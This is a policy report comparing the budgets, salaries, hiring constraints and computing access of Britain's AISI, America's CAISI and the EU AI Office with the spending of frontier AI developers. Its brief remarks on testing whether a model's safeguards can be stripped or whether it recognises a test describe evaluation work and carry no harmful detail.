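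Estimates also disagree because they price compute differently. Epoch AI's main historical method estimates how much value the chips, servers and networking equipment lose during the training run, then adds the cost of energy. By this method, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 frontier models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the paper behind that work, also reports estimates based on cloud rental prices, which were about twice as high on average. It treats these as overestimates, since developers usually own their chips or negotiate private terms. For four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, it adds research staff and experiments, which gives the cost of developing the model rather than of the final run alone.

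More recent estimates still put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after inflation. It has about doubled each year, which is slower than the earlier trend and much slower than the growth of Anthropic's total computing bill. Developers may be spending a larger share of their money on experiments and serving customers, or the database may be missing the most expensive recent models, whose makers publish few details.

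Final runs were already a small share of research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, including about $500 million on the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, they used stock-market filings by two Chinese developers and estimated that final runs took about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error, and one video model accounts for much of MiniMax's figure, but in all three cases most of the money went on research other than final runs.

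An institute avoids the final training run and nearly all of this exploration. It still needs some computing for its own experiments, especially for elicitation.

### The same budgets against other denominators

The table compares each company amount with the $10 million maximum for CAISI in fiscal 2026 and AISI's $88 million for 2025/26. The years do not match exactly because companies and outside researchers have not produced every figure for every year.

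| Company amount | Size | Type of figure | Multiple of CAISI's budget | Multiple of AISI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's capital spending, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | Company plan | 20,500 | 2,300 |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | About $40 billion | Company accounts, annualised by You | 4,000 | 450 |
| OpenAI's total spending, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited, leaked | 3,400 | 390 |
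| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | About $5 billion | Estimate by Denain and Wu | 500 | 57 |
| Anthropic's share-based pay, first half of 2026 at an annual rate | At most $4.6 billion | Calculated from company accounts | 460 | 52 |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | Estimate by Denain and Wu | 50 | 6 |
| One run of 10²⁶ FLOP | About $225 million | Worked example | 22 | 3 |
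| MiniMax's research computing, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Company filing | 14 | 1.6 |

AISI's budget is close to the cost of a training run and more than half of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. CAISI's budget is far below both. Governments cannot afford to train frontier models, but Britain, at least, may be able to afford to test them.

These multiples go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing spending was growing about threefold a year, according to You. If its spending on research computing grew at that rate from $5 billion in 2024, it reached about $15 billion in 2025, or 170 times AISI's budget, up from 57 times. Britain's extra £120 million for AISI would not offset one year of such growth, even if AISI could spend it all at once.

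### Research payroll

For much of an institute's work, payroll would be a better basis for comparison than computing spending, because designing tests and interpreting results depend on people. But no comparable payroll figure is available for research staff at the main developers. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending does not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 50 for each of AISI's technical experts, but that total includes sales, legal and administrative staff.

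The bound on share-based pay allows a rough estimate of the payroll gap. Suppose Anthropic's equity awards came to $2 billion in the first half of 2026 and half of this went to researchers and engineers who build and test models. Even without salaries, that $1 billion would be about 23 times AISI's entire budget for six months. The split is a guess, and a quarter would give about 11 times. Accounting rules also value equity when the company grants it, so employees may receive far more or far less than the recorded cost. Within that range, the payroll gap is still bigger than the gap with a single training run, which suggests that AISI would find it easier to buy enough computing for its tests than to match developers' spending on people.

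### Spending on safety testing

None of the company totals above separates safety testing from other work. Denain and Wu observe that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing. Safety spending is even harder to determine because it includes both staff and computing. The best available approach is to estimate how large a developer's testing budget would have to be to exceed an institute's.

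AISI's $88 million budget equalled about 0.26% of OpenAI's total spending in 2025, and CAISI's $10 million equalled about 0.03%. If OpenAI spent 1% of its money on safety testing, that was $340 million, nearly four times AISI's whole budget and 34 times CAISI's. If it spent 0.1%, that was $34 million, which is less than half of AISI's budget but still more than three times CAISI's. Nobody outside the company can say which share is closer to the truth, so the published figures support neither the claim that developers outspend AISI on testing by hundreds or thousands to one nor the claim that AISI has caught up.

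Only part of AISI's budget pays for testing. If half of it did, the break-even share of OpenAI's spending would fall to 0.13%.

A developer that disclosed its safety spending would also have to define it, because some of the work serves commercial purposes too. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, and security staff protect customers' data as well as the model's files. A company could include both and report a large safety budget, or count only pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities and report a small one. The narrower definition is closer to what AISI and CAISI do. For each major release, a developer could publish the staff time and computing used for those tests, including outside contractors' work, without revealing how it trained the model.

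## What pay scales and job adverts show about salaries

AISI and CAISI advertise almost the same maximum pay for a technical expert, although AISI's budget is far larger. AISI's maximum is £145,000, or about $193,000 at 75 pence to the dollar, and CAISI's is $197,200. The AI Office pays less, but its staff pay less tax. None of the three can offer equity, which is the main reason a research engineer can earn several times as much at a frontier developer.

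### Britain: an ordinary salary plus an allowance

Each British civil servant has a grade, and each department sets a pay range for each grade. Departments have little freedom to raise these ranges. The Cabinet Office's *Civil service pay remit guidance 2026 to 2027* requires a department to get approval from Treasury ministers if it wants to increase pay costs by more than 3.5%. AISI's non-technical staff are on ordinary civil service pay. In July 2026, for example, AISI offered £44,620 for someone to work on its pay and retention problems.

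For technical staff, AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert that closed on 30 September 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
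| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Staff receive the allowance in their normal pay, but it does not count towards their pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary, or about £21,600 a year at Level 7. If the whole £145,000 counted, the contribution would be £42,000.

The totals did not rise between 2025 and 2026. AISI's 2025 advert *Software Engineer* lists the same five, with lower base salaries and higher allowances. At Level 7, £5,835 moved from the allowance to base salary, so a new recruit gained only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

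AISI still pays well by the standards of British public research. *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), a job advert from The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, listed a salary of £45,505 to £51,241. AISI's lowest technical level starts 27% above the top of that range.

A department needs approval from the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister who controls public spending, to pay anyone more than £174,000. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) counts allowances towards this threshold but excludes normal pension contributions, and it requires separate approval for bonuses above £25,000. Pay can exceed the threshold with approval, but the Treasury examines a proposal more closely the further it goes above it. Departments must allow at least three weeks for a decision.

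Until mid-2025, the threshold above which new salaries needed the chief secretary's approval was £150,000, according to Markson (2025), *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*. AISI's top pay level was £5,000 below that threshold and is £29,000 below the current one. AISI therefore seems to have room to raise its maximum without needing approval, but it had not done so by September 2026.

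Secondments are another way round the limits. If a company lends AISI an employee who earns £250,000 and AISI reimburses £100,000, only the £100,000 counts towards the threshold. AISI could borrow a highly paid expert this way for less than its own top salary. If the lender were a frontier developer, however, the expert would be testing models for the government while employed by a company that makes them.

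### The United States: flexible bands under a fixed ceiling

Most American federal professionals are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades and adds a supplement for the local cost of labour. In 2026, pay including the supplement cannot exceed $197,200.

NIST has its own pay system, which replaces the General Schedule's 15 grades with a few broad bands and ties pay rises to performance. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), a February advert for a CAISI research scientist in bands IV and V (roughly grades 13 to 15), listed a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. A similar NIST advert two months earlier listed $120,579 to $195,200. In each case the maximum was the General Schedule's ceiling for that year, so NIST's bands let managers hire at a higher salary or promote faster, but they do not raise the most an employee can earn.

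Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, acknowledged at a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, presumably including special pay scales, and describes this as a fraction of what companies offer "even to median AI talent".

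Congress can raise the pay ceiling for specific kinds of job. NIST already has a temporary power to hire "critical technical experts". The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill from April, would extend that power from five years to seven. Obernolte's bill on CAISI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the centre its own similar power. CAISI could then pay these experts up to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026, which is 48% above the ordinary ceiling.

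But the June draft allows the centre no more than 15 of them. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have allowed "a sufficient number" of experts instead, according to the House Science Committee record. At the maximum rate, 15 experts would cost $4.4 million a year in salaries, a little over a fifth of the $20 million the bill would authorise, so the budget alone would not limit the centre to 15. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a broader House bill would authorise $300 million over fiscal 2027–2029 and let CAISI pay experts above the usual limits. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

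### The European Union: low grades and low tax

The AI Office employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents, and their pay depends largely on the type of contract. Contract agents belong to function groups. For 2027, the European Commission is recruiting paralegals in group III and all other recruits in group IV, which normally requires a university degree. Education and experience determine the starting grade within a group.

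Temporary agents have the same grades as officials, which for professional staff start at AD5. The range of grades in an advert can lead outsiders to expect a higher grade than they would get. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025) advertised for a team leader in the AI Office at grades AD5 to AD12. According to the annex, a temporary agent would normally start at AD5. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 if the job market or the candidate's experience justified it, and AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". The job required at least five years' experience after qualifying as a lawyer, four of them leading a team. Existing EU officials had priority, and in practice the higher grades were for them.

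Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in late 2025 that the Office's recent job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales left the Office little room to attract people from companies.

These salaries are worth more than they appear. EU staff pay income tax to the EU instead of to Belgium, usually at a much lower effective rate. Staff who move to Brussels from another country normally also receive an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic pay, and parents receive family allowances. A married recruit from Lisbon with two children can therefore take home considerably more than a single recruit from Brussels in the same grade.

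### Developers: salary is the visible part

California law requires most employers to include a salary range in job adverts, but the range need not cover bonuses or equity. Adverts for jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco therefore leave out what may be most of the pay. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus an unstated amount of equity. That was a leadership job, and most people who run evaluations earn less.

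Technical staff at leading AI companies can "easily earn compensation packages worth seven figures", according to Transformer, and a few have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest offers came in 2025, when companies were competing for a small number of well-known researchers, and they don't show what an evaluator would earn. The seven-figure claim is more useful, but it covers all technical staff without separating out those in safety jobs.

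Judging by its accounts, Anthropic's share-based pay is at most $4.6 billion a year, or about $870,000 for each of its 5,300 employees. The true average may be much lower, because that maximum also includes charitable donations, or somewhat higher, because Anthropic probably had fewer employees in the first half of the year. Engineers usually receive more equity than administrative staff, so a $1 million package for a senior researcher is entirely believable, but the accounts don't show whether it is typical.

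### The same engineer for four years

In this example, a single, childless research engineer could get the highest advertised pay at any of the institutes. The engineer might work for AISI in London, the AI Office in Brussels, or either CAISI or a developer in San Francisco. Pay stays the same for four years.

In this hypothetical example, the developer pays a salary of $350,000 and grants shares worth $1.6 million at the start. A quarter of the shares vest, or become the engineer's property, each year. The package is worth $750,000 a year at the original share price, which is deliberately below Transformer's seven figures. The engineer sells the shares as they vest and pays income tax on them.

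The tax figures are estimates at 2026 rates. They include employees' social security contributions and, in San Francisco, California's income tax. For Brussels, the example assumes tax of 20% and no allowances. Employer pension contributions are 28.97% of base salary at AISI and 5% of salary at CAISI. The rates for the AI Office (20%) and the developer (4%) are assumptions. The table rounds all amounts to the nearest $10,000.

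| Four-year total | Salary | Equity | Tax | Take-home pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, £145,000 a year | $770,000 | None | $300,000 | $470,000 | $120,000 |
| CAISI, $197,200 a year | $790,000 | None | $260,000 | $530,000 | $40,000 |
| AI Office, $120,000 a year | $480,000 | None | $100,000 | $380,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer, shares become worthless | $1,400,000 | $0 | $550,000 | $850,000 | $60,000 |
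| Developer, share price unchanged | $1,400,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,350,000 | $1,650,000 | $60,000 |
| Developer, share price doubles | $1,400,000 | $3,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $2,400,000 | $60,000 |

If the share price does not change, the engineer takes home 3.1 times as much at the developer as at CAISI and 3.5 times as much as at AISI. If the share price doubles, the ratios are 4.5 and 5.1. Before tax, the developer's package is 3.8 times CAISI's, so tax reduces the gap somewhat.

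Even if the shares become worthless, an engineer with a $350,000 offer takes home 60% more at the developer than at CAISI, so the higher pay doesn't depend on the shares. If the developer salary were only $200,000, the two jobs would pay about the same without the equity, and choosing the developer over a safe government salary would be a gamble on the shares.

At the higher pay in Obernolte's bill, $292,000 a year, the engineer would take home about $750,000 over four years. That is only $100,000 less than at the developer if its shares were worthless, but less than half of what the developer's package would bring in if the share price held.

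Low tax helps the AI Office almost as much. Its engineer earns 38% less than AISI's before tax but 19% less after tax. The expatriation allowance would add about $77,000 over the four years and nearly close the remaining gap.

AISI's better pension puts its engineer slightly ahead of CAISI's. Take-home pay and employer contributions total $590,000 at AISI and $570,000 at CAISI. The CAISI engineer receives contributions to a savings plan but would not qualify for the federal pension, which requires five years' service. NIST can extend the CAISI appointment to four years without a new competition, so the engineer would need another federal job to qualify.

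The comparison is probably least fair to AISI. Its engineers are more likely to be choosing between AISI and a developer's London office than considering a move to San Francisco, where technology salaries are usually higher. London housing is expensive, but housing in San Francisco generally costs even more.

### How many people $10 million would employ

Employers also pay for pensions, payroll taxes and insurance. If these add 30% to salaries, $10 million a year would pay for 39 engineers at the top of CAISI's scale, 39 at the top of AISI's or 64 at $120,000 in Brussels, but only 11 at the assumed developer package. Nothing would be left for computing, contractors or offices.

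On $10 million a year, CAISI has to choose between hiring more people and paying some of them more. If it hired 15 experts at $292,000 each, it could afford 16 more people at the ordinary ceiling of $197,200, for a total of 31 instead of 39. Losing eight posts might be worthwhile if CAISI could not otherwise hire the 15 experts, but it would be a waste if they would have come for $197,200 anyway. CAISI can't easily tell which candidates need the higher salary before making an offer.

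CAISI could not afford to match developers' pay, and AISI barely could. Paying 100 technical experts the assumed developer package would cost about $86 million a year, almost all of AISI's $88 million budget for 2025/26. That is about $60 million a year more than paying them all at Level 7. Britain's extra £120 million for AISI would cover the difference for less than three years, leaving nothing for more tests.

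Institutes do not need to match developers' pay for every hire, though. AISI's advert promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and early access to several developers' models. No developer can offer that access, because its competitors will not show it their unreleased models. Some researchers will accept less money in return for these benefits. Institutes also recruit from universities, and their salaries compare much better with academic pay. They have the most difficulty recruiting people who have recently worked on training or testing frontier models, because those are the people who could earn seven figures elsewhere.

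### Costs that salary tables miss

An engineer who leaves a developer gives up any shares that have not vested. In the example, an engineer who left after two years would lose shares worth $800,000 at the original price, slightly more than four years' salary at the top of CAISI's scale. If the share price had doubled, the loss would be $1.6 million.

The vested shares are also a problem because American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect a company in which they own shares. Small holdings are exempt, in many cases up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies, but a former employee of a developer could easily own a hundred times that. They would have to sell the shares or stay away from tests of that company's models, which could be the tests they understand best. CAISI recruits must declare their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.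 Employees required to sell can apply to postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets such as diversified funds. They still miss out on any later rise in the share price, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell at all.

The AI Office also applies conflict-of-interest rules to its contract agents. In Britain, departments have more discretion over how to manage conflicts, and outsiders may find it hard to learn what they decided. In September 2026, a House of Commons committee chair had to ask the government how it had assessed the conflict when the chair of a public research agency took a senior role at Anthropic. Strict rules shrink the pool of recruits, but under lax rules an evaluator could hold $1 million in a developer's shares and have an obvious reason to hope its next model passes, which would undermine the purpose of having independent testers.

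Nationality rules exclude many candidates before pay becomes an issue. NIST requires CAISI employees to be American citizens, and the work is in person in Washington or San Francisco. The AI Office accepts only EU citizens with a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists was "very small" and that many moved to the United States or to European cities other than Brussels. The Office also faces political pressure to recruit from all 27 member states.

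AISI has the widest choice, because it may be able to hire technical staff of any nationality. Security vetting narrows that choice for some jobs. Every recruit must pass basic checks, and the Misuse Red Team strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. According to AISI, that check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A foreign researcher who moves from California could start on unclassified work but might wait years for access to secret information, such as intelligence on biological weapons.

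The institutes also lose candidates because they hire slowly. Recruitment at the AI Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that applicants had taken other jobs while they waited. For the 2027 posts, candidates had to submit an expression of interest by 8 September 2026 and register in a separate EU database. The Commission will search its list of candidates whenever a post becomes vacant. Those it picks may then have to sit a computer-based test, and passing does not guarantee a job.

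In principle, CAISI has a faster hiring procedure. NIST can use direct-hire authority, a power for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates, to appoint a qualified person without ranking all the applicants or giving preference to military veterans. Other parts of the process suit a research job poorly. NIST classifies the CAISI research scientist as an IT specialist, so applicants must demonstrate competence in customer service, and a doctorate cannot substitute for the required experience. They must also pass a drug test. New recruits may serve a trial year, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. An engineer with a secure job elsewhere would reasonably see that as a drawback.

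AISI's hiring process can involve six stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders, though this is not unusual for research jobs in industry. An offer above £174,000 would need Treasury approval, which would add at least three weeks, and AISI would have to apply again if the candidate negotiated for more than the approved amount.

### What adverts cannot show

AISI may pay some people more than its adverts suggest. It says "most offers" fall between £65,000 and £145,000, so some presumably fall outside that range. The Treasury sometimes approves a higher range in case an exceptional candidate appears, but it forbids departments to advertise the higher range.

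An advertised range also doesn't show where in it people start. CAISI's maximum is about $75,000 above its minimum, so a team of 20 would cost about $1.5 million more a year at the top than at the bottom, before pensions. The uncertainty is much larger at developers, because two engineers with the same salary may have equity worth very different amounts depending on when they joined.

The most useful missing information is how many candidates declined offers from the three institutes, what they earned instead and whether pay was the reason. None of the institutes publishes this. Some candidates may have declined because of the location or the wait. Others saw the salary range and never applied.

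In its advert for the £44,620 job in pay and retention, AISI described both as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer, and asked for help with "non-standard reward approaches" and senior pay cases. AISI's leaders evidently thought in July 2026 that the existing allowances were not enough. The advert gives no figures for how many people they had failed to hire or how much more money it would have taken to hire them.

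## What computing inventories show about government access to machines

Britain, the United States and the European Union all pay for supercomputers that could help test AI, but their AI institutes cannot necessarily use them. Britain's AISI is the only one of the three institutes known to have guaranteed computing time. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is far too small to train a frontier model but big enough for most of the tests that an institute has to run on its own hardware.

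### Isambard-AI and the rest of Britain's public computing

Isambard-AI contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines an ordinary processor with an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that developers have used to train many frontier models. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a first phase of 168 chips and a second of 5,280. The AI minister also gave the total as 5,448 in a written answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK government's call for research proposals, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gives the number as 5,444, which is probably a slip.

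The machine cost £225 million to build, and TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* lists another £75 million in running costs over five years. It sits in a car park on the edge of Bristol. The site's electricity supply determined its size. The university first proposed 3,000 chips, the government asked for as many as the site's 5 megawatts would support, and the suppliers fitted 5,448.

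The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* required the full system by the end of September 2024. It opened on 17 July 2025, nearly ten months late. That was still fast for a public supercomputer, but by then Nvidia was selling a newer generation of chips.

Several bodies allocate time on the machine. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs competitions, and its *AIRR compute opportunity* offers each project 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip for one hour). The government's Sovereign AI fund awards up to 1 million GPU-hours to each start-up it backs, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. TechInformed put the university's own share at about 5%.

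AISI decides how to use its time on the machine. In November 2023 the UK government promised the taskforce that became AISI "priority access", and DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed AISI a dedicated track. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) confirms that AISI uses the machine, but neither DSIT nor the university gives a figure for AISI's share.

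Isambard-AI provides about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if it runs continuously. A 10% share would give AISI the equivalent of 545 chips all year. At $2 per chip-hour, the price in the earlier training example, that would be worth about $9.5 million, almost as much as CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026. A 1% share would be less than half of what a single start-up can win.

AISI also competes with many other users for time on the machine. About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used it in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* list AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and rule out commercial use. The awards to start-ups appear to conflict with that rule, so ministers' priorities for the machine seem to have shifted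 since 2023.

Isambard-AI is the larger part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's pool of public AI computing. In April 2026 the rest was Dawn, a Cambridge machine with about 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a Cambridge machine called Zenith instead, presumably the result of UKRI's planned £36 million upgrade to Dawn.

DSIT intends to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. It will rent some of the new capacity, and UKRI has up to £250 million for cloud computing. A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, costing up to £750 million, is due in 2027 and will run scientific simulations and AI.

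### How far Isambard-AI is from training a frontier model

DSIT measures AIRR in "AI exaFLOPS": 21 in 2025 and 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, but these are 8-bit operations, which use short and imprecise numbers. Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS come to about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. For the 16-bit arithmetic more usual in training, each chip has a peak of 989 trillion, or about 10¹⁵, the same as the H800 in the earlier example. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, the whole machine delivers:

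5,448 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size would take about 54 days on Isambard-AI if no one else used the machine. Under the same conditions, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over seven years. If that run had started the day the machine opened, it would still need almost three more years when the machine's grant ends in December 2029.

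Even these times are optimistic, because they are based on 40% utilisation, which is above Denain and Wu's range. At 25%, as in the earlier example, the two runs would take 86 days and nearly 12 years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could shorten them by about half at best.

Simon McIntosh-Smith, the machine's director, told TechInformed that a latest-generation model "would take us a few weeks". Four weeks at 40% utilisation gives about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold. That is enough to train a useful language model, which Britain could not easily do on public machines before, but not the kind of model AISI most needs to test.

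Epoch AI measures developers' sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips needed to match a site's peak speed (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Isambard-AI has roughly 5,400. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site had 100,000 in September 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025, just before Isambard-AI opened. With 300,000, a developer could finish the 54-day run in a day and the seven-year run in seven weeks.

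The record for a single site has doubled every seven months. If it kept to that pace after June 2025, the largest site had about 1.6 million H100 equivalents by November 2026, around 300 times Isambard-AI's capacity. Electricity use gives a rough check on this. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) ranks these sites first in November 2026:

| Site | Estimated power for computing equipment | Multiple of Isambard-AI's 5 megawatts |
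|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | 207 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 189 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts | 165 |

Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the gap in computing is wider than the gap in power. The estimates are rough. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, a third more, which would rank it first. Company totals are larger but cover several sites. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that SpaceXAI was heading for a total of 1.44 million GPUs.

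DSIT's target of 420 AI exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips. Britain therefore plans to have about as much computing power across all of AIRR by 2030 as one developer had at a single site in the autumn of 2024. To reach the target, AIRR has to double about every 14 months, half the pace at which the single-site record has grown.

### American and European machines

The US government's supercomputers are much bigger than Britain's. The Energy Department's laboratories run El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, which took the first three places in the June 2025 TOP500, a world ranking that appears in TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. Aurora, the slowest of the three, was nearly five times as fast as Isambard-AI, which came 11th. But the ranking is a poor guide to AI computing power because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which suits physics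 simulations, and because developers generally don't enter their largest clusters.

CAISI would need the Energy Department's agreement to use any of the three. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and scientists compete for time on the other two. None of them uses Nvidia GPUs, so engineers would have to adapt some software. The laboratories' secure buildings and staff, some of whom are cleared to handle weapons secrets, may be more useful to CAISI than their computers. CAISI has no publicly known allocation on those computers.

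The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme since 2024, gives American researchers free use of computers and software from many suppliers. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a university guide, recommends it for jobs that need hundreds of advanced chips and for credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the scheme into law, Roll Call reported. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill as well as the one on CAISI, described the scheme as a resource for researchers and students. It is therefore more likely to help academics who want to check CAISI's findings than to help CAISI itself.

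The EU's AI Factories offer computing, data and technical help to European companies and researchers. They are centred on public supercomputers, most of which the EU shares with its member states through the EuroHPC partnership. JUPITER in Germany, the largest of these in the June 2025 ranking, uses the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI and was 3.7 times as fast. Britain is also a member of EuroHPC, and DSIT said that British researchers and businesses already use some of the partnership's machines and AI Factories.

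The AI factories exist to help Europeans build AI, but the AI Office needs computing time to test models built by others. The Office's parent department, DG CONNECT, also oversees the EU's part in EuroHPC, which should make that time easier to arrange. However, no share reserved for the Office is publicly known, and it may find it simpler to let its testing contractors rent computing and bill the Office for it.

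| Resource | Who runs it | Size | What the institute can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, on a government grant | 5,448 GH200 chips | Dedicated access for AISI, share unpublished |
| Cambridge's part of AIRR | University of Cambridge | About 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026, before Zenith | Dedicated access to AIRR for AISI, share unpublished |
| El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora | US Energy Department laboratories | 5 to 8 times Isambard-AI in the TOP500 | No known allocation for CAISI |
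| National AI Research Resource | Agencies and companies together | Hundreds of chips for a large project | Meant for researchers and students |
| AI Factories | Supercomputing centres in EU member states | JUPITER alone is 3.7 times Isambard-AI in the TOP500 | No known allocation for the AI Office |

### What an institute needs machines for

None of these supercomputers is much help in testing an unreleased frontier model, because the model's files stay with the developer. AISI's software sends each task to the developer's interface, the developer's chips run the model, and the answer comes back. AISI's job advert *Software Engineer* includes the duty of fixing bugs that appear during a testing exercise when a developer changes that interface. AISI mostly has to supply ordinary servers to run imitation networks and the programs that mark the answers. A higher usage limit from the developer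 would speed up such a test, but more chips in Bristol would not.

The institute has to run downloadable models itself. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Each Isambard-AI node, a unit of four chips, has 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Only 384 gigabytes of that is the fast memory attached to the GPUs, so the model needs three nodes, and a fourth leaves room for working data. Running the 16 chips in those four nodes for a month uses about 11,700 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the smallest award in UKRI's open competition. Fifty copies running at once, enough for a large test, would occupy 800 chips, or 15% of the machine.

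An institute therefore needs hundreds of chips for this kind of work, not hundreds of thousands. CAISI has a particular reason to want them because it assesses Chinese models, and testing one through its maker's interface would mean sending the test questions to a company in China.

Retraining a model takes more memory than running it. To find out whether someone could strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, an institute has to try it, for example by retraining the model on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers. Full retraining commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would fill the fast memory of about 170 chips, not counting working data. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need far fewer chips.

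Researchers who study a model's internals also need its files, since a developer's interface normally returns only text. With a modest number of chips, they can check, for example, whether a downloadable model's internal activity changes when it appears to recognise a test, but the result may not hold for the closed models that matter most.

Confidential tests are the hardest to accommodate. If a question draws on intelligence about biological weapons, sending it through a developer's interface puts it on the developer's machines, and a promise not to keep records may not satisfy the agency that supplied the intelligence. Isambard-AI may not be suitable either, because it serves thousands of outside users. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned for attacks by state-sponsored hackers, but they were designing a machine for open research. DSIT wrote that AISI needs computing "embedded within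 trusted environments". AISI has also advertised for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* whose work includes protecting model files and GPUs, so it seems to have, or expect to have, sensitive models on hardware it controls.

To test a closed model in secret, either the developer has to let the model weights, which are its most valuable files, leave its premises, or the government has to trust the developer to protect government secrets on those premises. Neither a secure government machine nor more public computing would settle that choice.

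### Money and credits from developers

Developers also supply resources directly. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants, computing time and advice to outside researchers working to make AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Microsoft also pledged support, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no amount. The fund then stood at over £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, for some 60 projects in eight countries. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and several charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also back the project.

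The sums are much larger at the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026. The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, with £100 million of government money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Both will also give the lab "trusted access" to their models. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies' £200 million is not cash.

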